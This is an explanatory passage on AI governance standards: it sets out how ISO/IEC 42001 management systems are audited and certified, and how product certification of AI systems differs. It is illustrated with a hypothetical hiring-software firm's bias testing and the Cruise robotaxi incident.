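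A separate standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), or ISO/IEC 42005, explains how to carry out an AI system impact assessment. It came out in May 2025, about 17 months after the requirement it supports. The first part covers the process, including when to assess, who is responsible, who approves the result, and where to set thresholds for sensitive and restricted uses. The second part covers what to record, including unintended uses, data quality, the geographical area and languages of deployment, the people directly affected, benefits and harms, and system failures. The standard also includes a template and an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 42001.

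ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so organisations cannot be certified to it. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) contrasts it with ISO/IEC 42001 on this point and describes it as a way to determine how an individual AI system affects people, society and the environment. It is closer to an examination of the product than ISO/IEC 42001 is, but the organisation makes the assessment itself and may decide whether outsiders see the result, unless the law requires disclosure.

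### The 38 controls and the statement of applicability

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 lists 38 controls in nine groups. Under the three policy controls, the organisation writes an AI policy, checks how its other policies relate to AI, and reviews the AI policy from time to time. The two on internal organisation cover the allocation of roles and a process for reporting concerns, for which the guidance recommends anonymity and protection from reprisals. Five controls concern documenting the resources behind an AI system, including data, tools, computing power and people. The four on impact assessment repeat much of clause 6.1.4 and add that assessments should cover the system's whole life cycle.

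The largest group has nine controls and covers the system from objectives and specifications through design, testing and deployment to monitoring and technical documentation. It also requires the organisation to keep event logs, at least while the system is in use. The five data controls cover management, acquisition, quality, provenance and preparation.

Of the remaining ten controls, four concern information: what users need to know, how outsiders can report adverse impacts, how the organisation will tell users about incidents, and what it must report to others. Three deal with responsible use, including use in line with the system's intended purpose. The last three deal with suppliers, customers and the division of responsibilities among everyone involved.

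None of the 38 controls mentions bias, fairness or human oversight. These subjects appear in Annex B, which gives guidance on each control. Annex B is labelled "normative", which normally means binding, but organisations do not have to justify departing from its guidance. The difference between controls and guidance matters most for testing. The control on verification and validation requires the organisation to define and document its measures and specify criteria for using them, but only the guidance recommends evaluating the system against those criteria. An organisation could hardly skip that evaluation for long, though, because clause 8.1 requires it to implement its controls and monitor whether they work.

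The organisation does not have to use every control in Annex A, and it may add its own. It must determine which controls its risk treatment needs, compare them with the annex to check for omissions, and produce a statement of applicability. The statement lists the necessary controls and explains why controls were included or excluded. A note to the term's definition requires the statement to reflect all identified risks and the measures against them. The organisation can justify excluding a control by showing that its risk assessment makes the control unnecessary, or that no outside requirement calls for it. An exclusion can also apply to only some of its AI systems.

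Part of the hiring firm's statement might read as follows. The standard does not require the last column, but without it an auditor would have to look elsewhere to find out what the firm does.

| Control | Decision | Reason | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Included | Rankings affect people's chances of a job | Assesses impacts yearly and before major changes |
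| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Included | The first test gave a ratio of 0.72 | Compares shortlist rates before every release and blocks any release below 0.9 |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Included | Real applicants may differ from those in the test | Checks rates at each employer every month |
| A.7.4 Quality of data | Included | Past hiring decisions carried the bias into the model | Checks new training data for signals such as career breaks |
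| A.8.3 External reporting | Included | Applicants may notice errors that recruiters miss | Provides a complaint form on job pages |
| A.7.6 Data preparation | Excluded for the coding assistant | The firm prepares no data for it | Nothing |
| The firm's own control | Added | Employers may reject low-ranked applicants unread | Shows recruiters ten random low-ranked applications for each vacancy |

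The entries for bias combine general controls on testing, monitoring and data. A firm that had not looked for bias could include the same three controls, test only for speed and accuracy, and have a statement of applicability that looked just as complete. The reasons given in the statement therefore matter more to a reader than the number of controls. StackAware applied all the controls in Annex A, but that alone does not show how thoroughly it applied any of them.

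### Internal audit and corrective action

Clause 9 requires the organisation to monitor and measure what it has decided needs monitoring, and to conduct internal audits at planned intervals. These audits must establish whether the management system meets the organisation's own requirements and those of ISO/IEC 42001, and whether staff are putting it into practice. The organisation sets the frequency and methods, taking into account the importance of each process and the results of earlier audits. It must choose auditors so that the audits are objective and impartial. Top management then reviews the results, along with trends in nonconformities and changes in what interested parties need.

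At the hiring firm, an accountant with audit training picks four of the last nine software releases and asks for the bias test results. Version 3.4 has none because an engineer classed it as a minor update and skipped the test. The firm's own rule requires a test before every release, so skipping it is a nonconformity whether or not the version was biased.

Clause 10.2 first requires the firm to control and correct the problem and deal with its consequences. The firm runs the missing test, gets a ratio of 0.87, goes back to version 3.3 and offers the affected employers a new ranking of their applicants. These steps are correction, whereas corrective action, in the standard's sense, means eliminating the cause so that the problem does not recur. The firm has to review the nonconformity, determine its causes, look for similar cases, and evaluate whether it needs to act on the cause. It checks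 the five releases that the accountant had not sampled and finds another without a test. It also finds that nobody had defined a minor update. The firm changes its release tool so that no version can go out without a test result, and checks three months later that engineers have not found a way around it.

This part of ISO/IEC 42001 is the most likely to improve a product, because one missed test leads the firm to look for others and change its process. It works here only because the engineer broke a rule the firm had set. If the firm had never decided to test for bias, the accountant would have had no missing result to find.

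### A good process with a bad product

Across all these clauses, ISO/IEC 42001 fixes the questions an organisation must answer and leaves most of the answers to the organisation.

| Matter | What ISO/IEC 42001 fixes | What the organisation decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | It must be documented and reflect the organisation's situation | Which units, products and activities to include |
| AI policy | Two commitments and a framework for objectives | Its principles and level of detail |
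| Objectives | They must fit the policy and be measurable if practicable | Which results to aim for, and any targets |
| Risk criteria | They must separate acceptable from unacceptable risks | The measure and the limit |
| Impact assessment | It must cover individuals, groups, societies and foreseeable misuse | The method, the intervals and, within the law, who sees the result |
| Controls | The organisation must compare its own with Annex A and give reasons | Which controls to use and how strictly |
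| Internal audit | It must be impartial and take place at planned intervals | The frequency, the methods and the auditors |

The main criticism of the standard, which follows from the right-hand column, is that an organisation can conform while its product performs badly. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 women in the hiring firm's second test were over 50. The software shortlisted 24 of them, or 12%, and 197 of the other 800, which gives the total of 221 women behind the ratio of 0.92. Women over 50 were half as likely to be shortlisted as men, whose rate was 24%, but the firm did not notice because it compared only women with men. An auditor could still find every requirement met, because the firm assessed the risk it had identified, applied its controls, kept its records and corrected its mistakes.

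An alert auditor might still ask about age, since the guidance in Annex B recommends considering the needs of particular groups, including elderly people and workers. If the firm answers that its risk assessment did not identify age as a problem, the auditor can question whether the assessment process gives valid results, as clause 6.1.2 requires. No clause requires a comparison by age, so whether this becomes a nonconformity depends on the auditor's knowledge and persistence.

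Defenders of the standard can reply that it is meant to govern processes. Dhiman points out that it covers how an organisation runs its AI governance and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contract or law. A single risk limit could not suit hiring software, a tumour detector and a chatbot. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), a proposal for assessing AI in physical systems such as robotaxis, also distinguishes an organisation's conformity from an evaluation of the system it governs, and notes that ISO/IEC 42001 does not certify the safety or security of a deployed system. It proposes attaching a separate technical diagnosis to each audit finding without changing the finding.

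The reply is sound within its limits, and the standard does address results. Top management must ensure that the system achieves its intended results, and the organisation must consider corrective action when its controls fail to achieve them. A firm that set a limit of 0.9, measured 0.72 and kept selling without treating the risk or reviewing its controls would not conform. The criticism therefore applies mainly to organisations that set low targets or do not check their results. It is hard to tell how common these are among certificate holders. *LAAF* notes that evidence on adoption is thin because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

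A standard can cover only processes and still require organisations to disclose their choices. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to make their policy and list of necessary controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and it does not require them to publish their risk criteria. An employer comparing two certified suppliers of hiring software would have to ask each one what limit it had set and which groups it had tested for.

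## How an AI management system is audited and certified

A certification body audits an AI management system in two stages, and someone outside the audit team then decides whether to issue a certificate. The certificate lasts three years, with a surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a full reassessment before it expires.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets out this procedure for all management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds rules for AI. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body uses to examine certification bodies, reproduces the main clauses of both standards as published. Auditors also use ISO 19011, which gives advice on topics such as planning and sampling but contains no requirements.

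In this example, the client is the 60-person firm that sells hiring software. It wants a certificate that covers its ranking software and its use of a coding assistant, but not the video interview product it plans to retire.

### Application and scope

The firm tells the certification body what scope it wants and describes its sites, processes, staff, legal obligations and outsourced work. It must also disclose whether a consultant helped build the management system and, if so, name the consultant. The certification body checks that it is competent to do the job, and it must give reasons if it declines.

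Under ISO/IEC 42006, the certification body has to ensure that the scope includes "all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system". This would stop the firm from certifying the design of its ranking software while leaving out the monitoring. Because "system" is singular, however, the clause does not clearly stop the firm from leaving out a separate product. Another clause requires the client's risk assessment to include connections with services that lie partly outside the scope. If the ranking software used video scores as an input, the auditor would have to ask how the firm controlled the risks they bring. If the two products share nothing, the firm can probably exclude one of them.

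### Who may carry out the audit

ISO/IEC 42006 links audit competence to technical areas. An area can be a field of AI, such as computer vision, or an application, such as fraud detection, or a combination of the two. For the hiring firm, it might be language processing in recruitment. The certification body defines the knowledge the area requires and assembles a team that has it.

Every auditor on the team must know the basic concepts of AI, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risks of the client's sector. Members can divide other subjects, including bias, data quality and machine learning methods, so a former data scientist can work alongside an experienced information security auditor. The team as a whole must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system.

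An auditor needs, at a minimum, education or training equivalent to university level, four years of work in information technology or data protection, one year of work related to AI systems, 24 hours of training and some recent audit experience. One year of AI work may not be enough to recognise a poorly designed bias test. The audit team can bring in a technical expert to advise, but the expert may not act as an auditor.

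Team leaders normally need experience of three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but during a two-year transition period three information security audits will do instead. JSA's *JIS Q42006*, a draft of the Japanese edition of ISO/IEC 42006, counts this period from the year after publication, which would allow the substitution until the end of 2027.

Accreditation does not necessarily show a buyer which technical areas a certification body knows. India's NABCB decided against dividing accreditation by sector in its *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026), so a buyer of hiring software there would have to ask whether the auditors knew about recruitment.

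ISO/IEC 17021-1 prohibits certification bodies from offering management system consultancy, and from offering internal audits to the clients they certify. ISO/IEC 42006 details how these rules apply to AI. The certification body may not advise an ISO/IEC 42001 client on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk management, and it may not evade the ban on internal audits by calling them inspections or assessments. It may teach public courses that contain only generic information, and it may visit the client beforehand to settle the scope and check whether the client is ready. During the audit it can point out where the client could improve, without recommending a specific solution. If a consultancy with ties to the certification body has advised the client, the usual safeguard is to wait two years before certifying.

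These rules keep auditors from judging their own work, though the client still chooses and pays the certification body.

ISO/IEC 42006 also requires certification bodies to have insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, for personal injury, property damage and financial loss, in proportion to their clients' turnover. According to a note in the standard, this covers damage from breaches of organisational duties linked to non-compliance with ISO/IEC 42001, not product liability. A job applicant whom an AI system ranked unfairly should therefore not expect compensation from the certification body's insurer.

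### How long the audit takes

Annex A of ISO/IEC 42006 governs audit time, and certification bodies have to follow it. According to the contents list of an earlier draft, printed with the final draft in ISO (2025), the starting point is the number of people under the organisation's control who are involved in AI life cycle processes. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a page from an audit firm, gives figures that it attributes to the standard. These are some of them, in auditor days (one auditor working for one day):

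| People involved with AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 16–25 | 7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |
| 46–65 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| 126–175 | 13 | 9 | 17.5 |

NABCB uses the same client categories, but its criteria cite a clause number from a draft, so the figures in the published annex may differ.

Part-time staff and contractors count according to their hours. Suppose 14 of the hiring firm's employees work full time on the AI within the scope, six support staff spend half their time on it, and two contractors each work two days a week. That makes 14 + 3 + 0.8, or about 18 people. The firm has several roles, so it needs 9.5 auditor days, which two auditors could finish in a working week.

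The certification body then adjusts the figure. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, considers the complexity of the AI system, the sensitivity of its use and the client's dependence on outsiders. ISO/IEC 17021-1 also lists the number of sites, the results of earlier audits and the risks of the client's products as factors. If the certification body added a hypothetical 20% because hiring decisions are sensitive, the total would be 11.4 days. It could divide the days among the team as it liked, but could not reduce the total. Checking how the client corrects any nonconformities takes extra time.

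It is less clear whether a technical expert's time counts towards the total. ISO/IEC 17021-1 excludes it, but ISO/IEC 42006 describes the times in its annex as covering the audit team and any technical experts on site. If the expert's days count, bringing in a data scientist could leave the auditors with less time.

Headcount is a poor guide to how many people the AI could harm, though it is a sensible guide to how much organisation there is to examine, since more staff usually means more procedures and more people to interview. A company with eight people who build and run a chatbot for five million users would need 6.5 auditor days, whereas a company where 130 employees use a purchased writing assistant would need 9. The certification body could add time for the chatbot's risks, but it would have to add 38% just to reach 9 days.

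The measure also counts only people. If the hiring firm replaced ten of its 18 people with software agents that write and test code, its audit would fall from 9.5 days to 6.5, although someone would still need to check how the firm controls the agents' work.

### Stage 1 and stage 2

In stage 1, the auditors check whether the management system's documentation is complete and whether the client is ready for the main audit. They read the AI policy, the risk assessment, the statement of applicability and the other documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires. At the hiring firm, they would confirm that the 0.9 limit on shortlist rates addresses a risk the firm has identified.

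Before the audit, the certification body must ask whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code or raw data. If the auditors need that material to do the audit, they have to wait until the client arranges access. The hiring firm might not want to send out applicants' personal data, but it could let an auditor view records at its office with the names removed.

Cloud Security Alliance's *ISO 42001 Lessons Learned from Auditing and Implementing the Framework* reports that stage 1 usually takes one or two days. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a stage 1 visit that begins with an opening meeting and includes a discussion of business aims with top management. Stage 1 ends with a written report to the client on anything that could become a nonconformity in stage 2. The certification body leaves the client enough time to deal with these concerns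 before stage 2, which it can postpone or cancel.

In stage 2, the auditors must establish whether the management system is effective in practice, whether the client follows its own policies and procedures, and whether it has achieved its objectives. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires them to use interviews, observation, and reviews of documents and records. They can do some of the work remotely if the certification body has analysed the risks beforehand.

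At the hiring firm, an auditor might pick five releases and ask for their bias tests, interview the engineer who approved one of them, and trace a complaint from the form on a job page to the person who answered it. The firm can object to a particular auditor. It also knows the dates and the audit plan in advance, so it has time to put its records in order and rehearse its staff, but faking convincing test records for months when nobody ran a test would be harder.

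An auditor who checks only a sample of records can miss many failures. Suppose the firm has 40 employers as customers and is supposed to check the shortlist rates at each of them every month, which makes 480 checks a year. Staff have skipped 48 of them, or 10%. An auditor who picks 12 of the 480 at random has about a 28% chance of finding none of the skipped checks. With 25, the chance is still about 7%. Auditors often choose records by judgement instead, which may uncover problems sooner, but ISO 19011 notes that nobody can then estimate the uncertainty statistically. The audit report must include a statement that the audit relied on sampling.

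Neither standard requires the auditors to test a model. The list of methods is open-ended, so they could ask an engineer to rerun the bias test while they watched. This would check that the firm's procedure works as described, using the firm's own data and limit. In the earlier example, the software shortlisted women over 50 half as often as men. The auditors would find this only if somebody asked for the results by age, and an auditor who knows about discrimination in recruitment is more likely to ask.

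### Nonconformities and the decision

The auditors must record each nonconformity against a specific requirement, with the evidence. They may not suggest its cause or a remedy, since they would then be acting as consultants, and they may not downgrade it to an "opportunity for improvement".

ISO/IEC 17021-1 classes a nonconformity as major if it affects the management system's ability to achieve its intended results, and as minor otherwise. If the hiring firm had skipped the monthly check for one employer in March, that would probably be minor. If it had released versions for half a year without testing any of them for bias, the auditors should grade that as major. Many cases fall in between. The 48 skipped checks could be a series of small lapses or a sign that the monitoring does not work, and two competent auditors could grade them differently.

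Before certifying a client, the certification body must verify that the client has corrected any major nonconformity and dealt with its cause. If it cannot do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat stage 2. For a minor nonconformity, it only has to accept the client's plan for dealing with it. A newly certified client may therefore still have known minor nonconformities, and buyers will not normally hear of them because audit findings are confidential unless the client publishes them.

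The audit team recommends whether to certify, but someone else at the certification body decides. Whoever reviews the audit report must meet the same experience criteria as the auditors. The person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge, as long as another employee has done the review. The reviewer can catch a finding that the evidence does not support, or a major problem that the team graded as minor, but is less likely to catch something the auditors never looked at, because the reviewer works mainly from their file. A client that disagrees with the decision can appeal, and the certification body must give the appeal to people who took no part in the audit or the decision.

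### Surveillance and renewal

The first surveillance audit must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. It need not cover the whole management system, but the auditors always look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, earlier nonconformities, changes, and how the client uses its certificate in advertising. ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certification body to adapt the surveillance programme to the risks of the client's AI and justify it. The lead auditor's positive conclusion is enough to keep the certificate valid, without a second person's decision.

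The hiring firm could replace its ranking model several times in the year between visits. It must tell the certification body without delay about anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives examples, including new owners, new key staff and major changes to processes, but does not list a new model. The firm could reasonably say that its management system exists to handle new models, and that it has nothing to report as long as each one passes the usual tests. The certification body can visit at short notice, but only if it receives a complaint or learns of a change.

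In the third year, a recertification audit covers the whole management system again, including its performance since the last certification decision. The auditors may need to repeat stage 1 if the organisation, its management system or the law has changed significantly. If the certificate expires before recertification is finished, the certification body can restore it within six months once the outstanding work is complete. After those six months, the client needs at least a new stage 2.

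### Reading the certificate

A certificate for the hiring firm might contain the following entries, all of them invented.

| Entry | On the certificate | What it means for a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation and site | The firm's office in Leeds | Work at an unlisted office is not covered |
| Standard | ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | The firm has a certified management system; nobody has certified the software |
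| Scope | Development and provision of applicant ranking software; use of an AI coding assistant | The video interview product is missing |
| Roles | AI producer, provider and customer | The firm builds and supplies the ranking software but only uses the coding assistant |
| Statement of applicability | Version 2 | The buyer has to ask the firm for the list of controls itself |
| Dates | 10 June 2026 to 9 June 2029 | The certificate has not expired, but the certification body may have suspended it |
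| Issuer and number | Certification body, accreditation symbol, certificate number | The buyer can use these details to check the certificate |
| Note | The certificate does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services | The firm may not put the certification mark on its software |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 lists what a certification document must contain, and ISO/IEC 42006 adds a note on labelling and the version of the statement of applicability. Neither standard expressly requires the document to state the client's roles, but *Customer Guidance and Gap Analysis* (2025), a guide for clients from the certification body ISOQAR, recommends including them in the scope.

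The scope deserves the closest reading because it can exclude some of a company's AI systems. One of ISOQAR's sample scopes covers a company only as the user of a hosted platform that validates and reports sales and marketing data, and only for use by certain managers in the sales and marketing teams. A company with that scope could also sell a medical chatbot that no auditor had examined and still truthfully call itself certified to ISO/IEC 42001.

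The rules give buyers some protection, since a client may not imply that its certificate covers activities outside the scope, and the certification body has to act against misleading claims. The hiring firm would break the first rule if it put its badge on the page for the video product. A badge at the foot of every page is harder to judge because it is not attached to any product, but an employer who came to the website to buy video scoring could easily assume it covers that product.

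To avoid this mistake, the employer can ask the certification body to confirm the certificate's status, scope and location, which it must normally do for anyone who asks. The employer should then ask the firm for the statement of applicability and find out whether the auditors looked at the product on offer, because even a product within the scope may not have been in their sample.

### How many certificates there are

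Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 has spread quickly. Gunji (郡司, 2026), in *AIMS適合性評価制度の概要*, slides from the Japanese accreditation body ISMS-AC, listed the certification bodies accredited in each country as of March 2026. In the United States, ANAB had accredited 11 and IAS nine, while TURKAK in Turkey had accredited seven and KAB in South Korea six. Six smaller entries bring the total to 47 accreditations, held by fewer than 47 certification bodies because some hold several. The list still described UKAS as running a pilot, although UKAS had accredited BSI by November 2025.

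The number of certificates is much less certain. *「AI 時代のルール（法・標準）とソフトウェアエンジニアリングに関する共同調査研究」別冊 3*, a report from the Japanese government agency IPA, put the number of companies certified under international schemes at about 40 in January 2026, including Microsoft, Google and Samsung. That would be fewer than one company per accreditation, so the true figure was probably higher. Private certificates also make counting harder. According to IPA, the certification body SGS began issuing them while ISO/IEC 42001 was still a final draft.

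National and regional bodies are still adopting ISO/IEC 42006. Japan adopted it in August 2026 as JSA's *JIS Q 42006：2026* (2026), and the public enquiry on the European edition, CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), closed on 10 October.

The market for AI management system certification could grow as much as the one for information security has. Gunji counts 144 organisations in Japan with accredited information security certificates at the end of that scheme's first year, in the early 2000s, and 8,435 in March 2026. By then, ISMS-AC had accredited 27 certification bodies for information security and two for AI.

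## What it means to audit an AI product

An assessor of an AI product has to find out how the product behaves, and evidence that its maker is well run is not enough. The hiring firm in the earlier example could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate even though its software shortlisted women over 50 half as often as men. Suppose an employers' association writes a scheme for hiring software that requires the shortlist rate for women in any age group to be at least 0.8 times the rate for men. In the firm's own test, with 200 women over 50 and 1,000 men, the ratio was 0.5, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.34 to 0.74. The software fails the rule because even the top of that range is below 0.8.

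The object of product certification is a specific AI system, according to ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), the proposal for what became the draft ISO/IEC 42007. "Product" here includes services, such as software that employers subscribe to.

A product scheme also needs firmer requirements than a management system standard does. The draft revision of ISO/IEC 17067, the guide to conformity assessment schemes, recommends stating requirements as results, with limiting values and tolerances where applicable, worded so that different assessors will apply them in the same way (ISO/IEC, 2025). ISO/IEC 42001 lets the hiring firm choose its own limit for bias, but the employers' association has to set a single limit for all suppliers.

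### The standards for laboratories, inspectors and certifiers

ISO/IEC 17000 defines the activities that make up an assessment, and a separate standard for each type of assessment body sets out what that body needs to work competently and impartially. For the ranking software, the work is divided under these standards as follows.

| Activity | Standard for the body | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
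|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | ISO/IEC 17025 | On a given set of applications, version 3.4 shortlists women over 50 at half the rate for men | Whether real applicants resemble those in the test |
| Inspection | ISO/IEC 17020 | Experienced recruiters judge the explanations beside each ranking clear enough to use | Whether other recruiters would agree |
| Verification of a claim | ISO/IEC 17029 | The firm's published figures for last year are true | Next year's figures |
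| Validation of a claim | ISO/IEC 17029 | It is plausible that the software will work for recruiting nurses | Whether it does |
| Product certification | ISO/IEC 17065 | The software described on the certificate meets all the scheme's requirements | Anything for which the scheme has no requirement |

The standards for testing and inspection do not contain a complete method for assessing conformity. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 shows that a laboratory can carry out certain kinds of test, but someone still has to design a test for bias and decide what counts as a pass. A supplier that advertises tests "by an accredited laboratory" may mean tests of loading speed, or tests that the laboratory's accreditation does not cover.

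ISO/IEC 17029 sets out a procedure for validating and verifying claims, which runs from the initial agreement to the final statement and also covers facts that come to light afterwards. ISO/IEC 17065 sets out a procedure for certifying products, which includes surveillance and changes to the certified product. Claims don't need surveillance in the same way, because validation and verification apply to a claim at one point in time.

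The words "verified" and "validated" can mislead buyers. In a 2024 working draft with the same title as the proposal, ISO/IEC noted that AI developers already use "verification and validation" for the stage of development when they check their own work. If the hiring firm writes that its software "has undergone validation", it may mean only that its engineers ran their usual tests before release.

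The working draft listed three ways for a laboratory to show its competence: accreditation, membership of a group whose members assess one another, and self-declaration. Accepting self-declaration saves a scheme money, but buyers then have only the laboratory's word that it knows how to test for bias.

### What keeps a product certificate valid

ISO/IEC 17065 requires a product certifier to work under a scheme. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 describes seven example types of scheme, which differ mainly in what the certifier does after issuing the certificate. These types were developed for certifying manufactured goods, so the right-hand column is one interpretation of how they might apply to the ranking software.

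| Type | Surveillance | A possible version for the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | None; the certificate covers the type examined | A certificate for version 3.4 alone |
| 1b | None; the certificate covers a whole batch | A certificate for 40 identical installed copies |
| 2 | Samples from the market | The certifier opens an ordinary customer account and repeats the tests |
| 3 | Samples from the factory, and checks on production | The certifier tests some releases before customers get them and examines how the firm makes them |
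| 4 | Samples from the factory, the market or both, and checks on production | The certifier can test releases, customer accounts or both |
| 5 | As type 4, with the option of auditing the management system | The certifier can also audit how the firm manages AI |
| 6 | Checks on a service or process, and audits of the management system | The certifier audits the firm and checks the hosted service |

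Copies of a program are identical, so a certifier has less reason to check individual copies for defects than a toaster inspector has to check individual toasters. But employers may configure the same hiring program differently. One might give extra weight to unbroken employment, which could bring back a bias against women with career breaks that the developer had removed. An auditor who tested the program only at the developer's office would miss this, but could find it by testing through customers' accounts.

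A product tested in the market is already in use, and ISO/IEC points out that corrective measures may then have limited effect. A firm can fix its hiring software in an afternoon, but by then employers may have turned down applicants and filled the jobs.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can contribute

A product certifier can build on a supplier's existing ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. According to the introduction to the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, management system certification can form part of a product scheme under ISO/IEC 17065, and the certifier can use the existing certification documents to avoid testing the same thing twice. If the scheme puts a mark on the product, ISO/IEC 17030, the standard for marks of conformity, also applies.

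In the hiring firm's case, the product certifier might accept the management system auditors' findings on staff training, complaints and release control. It would first have to check that the management system certificate is still valid and covers the ranking software. It would also have to measure shortlist rates itself, because the management system auditors were not required to.

The 2024 working draft of ISO/IEC 42007 records disagreement about how much weight certification to ISO/IEC 42001 deserves. The draft used the term "joint certification" for a scheme that combines it with product certification. Supporters considered the two certificates together the strongest basis for trust. Some critics found the new term unnecessary, since many product schemes already include the management system. Others did not want to rely on management systems at all, because an organisation sets its own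 objectives and assesses its own risks, perhaps less strictly than outsiders would accept. Another objection was that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence in view of the EU's legal requirements.

The objection to self-chosen objectives is a good reason to test the product as well as audit the management system. The European technical report CEN/CLC/TR 17894 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, 2024) names ISO/IEC 17065 as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI systems. But it also says that assessors of medical devices under the EU's former rules expected software makers to have their full quality assurance system assessed, because nobody can test software exhaustively.

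A certifier can test an AI product that screens job applications on only a tiny fraction of possible applications. If an application consisted of only 50 yes-or-no answers, there would be 2⁵⁰ possible applications, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Testing them all at 1,000 a second would take more than 35,000 years, and real applications also contain free text. Because testing covers so little, it matters how the firm looks for errors, handles complaints and decides that a new version is ready. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is some evidence about these processes.

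### The Cruise robotaxi incident

A road accident shows how much the two kinds of evidence can differ. In October 2023, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi stopped, then began a programmed manoeuvre to pull over while the pedestrian was still underneath it.

*CEDAR-42001* examines this incident in retrospect, using its method for extending ISO/IEC 42001 audits. The method turns clauses 4 to 10 of the standard into 159 questions. For each question, the assessor first records whether the evidence shows conformity. The assessor then records which part of the vehicle or organisation the evidence concerns, how mature the practice is on a five-level scale, how mature it should be given the danger, and what to do next. The parts are governance and seven layers of the technical system, from physical movement and sensors to human supervision.

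The public record of the Cruise incident points to problems in several of these parts. The taxi's perception system did not keep adequate track of where the pedestrian was. Its control software responded unsafely to a situation that its designers had not anticipated. Remote staff could not intervene before the manoeuvre was over. Investigators also found deficiencies in how the company communicated and reported the incident.

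A management system auditor could have examined Cruise's reporting directly by asking for the procedure and for records of earlier incidents. For perception and control, the auditor could have asked how Cruise looked for dangerous situations and tested how its taxis responded to them. The answers might have revealed a weak process, but they could not have shown what the taxi would do with a person underneath it. To find that out, someone would have had to run the scenario in a simulator or with a dummy on a test track.

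ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, two months after the incident, so the case does not show that a certified company had an unsafe car. *CEDAR-42001* also relies on documents published by others, and where these do not establish a practice, it records "not assessed" rather than a failure. The method's percentages come from a separate trial on an invented vehicle fleet, in which 89.9% of the audit entries conformed, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the method's baseline for high assurance. Other ways of scoring gave between 22.4% and 46.2%. Because the data are invented, these figures illustrate the method but do not show how often real certificate holders fall short.

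Product certification might have missed the fault too. A car should normally clear the road after a collision, so a certification scheme could well have required it to pull over, and the Cruise taxi would have passed that test. The scheme would have caught the fault only if it had covered collisions that leave someone under the car.

### What ISO/IEC 42007 asks a scheme owner to decide

The scheme owner, the organisation responsible for developing and maintaining a scheme, therefore strongly influences what a product certificate is worth. ISO/IEC 42007 will supplement ISO/IEC 17067 with guidance for scheme owners on AI systems. ISO/IEC (2025) opened the ballot on a committee draft in November 2025, and the public enquiry on the subsequent draft has closed. DAkkS, the German accreditation body, expects publication in late 2027, so the text can still change.

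The working draft of June 2024 is two stages out of date, but it shows the range of decisions the project set out to cover. The answers in the table are invented for the employers' association.

| Decision | What the scheme owner has to settle | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Which AI systems, for what purpose | Software that ranks applications in English for office jobs |
| Life cycle | Which stages the assessment covers | Testing, deployment and operation |
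| Components | Whether certifiers may assess a part on its own | No, only the complete ranking system |
| Properties | Which qualities of the system matter | Accuracy, fairness and explainability |
| Requirements | Which laws, standards and limits apply | Equality law where the employer recruits; a ratio of at least 0.8 |
| Activities | What assessors do, how thoroughly, and who may do it | Tests by an accredited laboratory, with larger samples for riskier uses |
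| Earlier results | Which existing evidence certifiers may accept | An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the software |
| Certificate | What it states and how long it lasts | Version, intended and excluded uses, two years |
| Updates | Which changes require a new assessment | Any change to the ranking model |

The working draft listed 25 properties, among them accuracy, privacy, truthfulness and trustworthiness. Some early readers objected that assessing them all would take too long. The drafters replied that a scheme would probably use only a few, and that a property would probably be dropped if nobody could express it as a requirement an assessor could check. "Trustworthiness" seems hard to defend by that standard, because two laboratories could hardly agree on how to measure it without first breaking it down into narrower properties. CEN/CLC/TR 17894 also lists applying terms and definitions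 in practice as a challenge for AI assessment.

Even the first row of the table, the object of assessment, is hard to define. BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 26741*, a proposal for a further standard, notes that ISO/IEC 42007 does not define how to describe an AI system as an object of assessment, and that current descriptions vary in structure, terminology and detail. One certifier might assess only the ranking model, while another includes the employer's settings and the screen on which recruiters read the list. Both could certify "the ranking software", but only the second would notice that the screen hides every candidate ranked below twentieth.

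A scheme owner also has to decide how much to leave to the certifiers. The draft of ISO/IEC 17067 warns that general rules make a scheme flexible but can lead to significant differences between assessments, while very detailed rules give consistent results but can narrow the scheme or delay improvements. For a property such as fairness, detailed rules seem worth these drawbacks. If each certifier could choose its own groups and limits, suppliers would have a reason to look for the most lenient certifier.

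### Assessing a facial emotion recognition system

Researchers in Austria had to make many of these decisions themselves when they assessed the software in RIOT, an art installation. RIOT shows a film and changes the plot according to the emotions that the software detects in webcam footage of the viewer's face. They used the Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalogue, a detailed questionnaire from a German research organisation. It covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each criterion, the assessor collects evidence and uses it to argue that the system is good enough.

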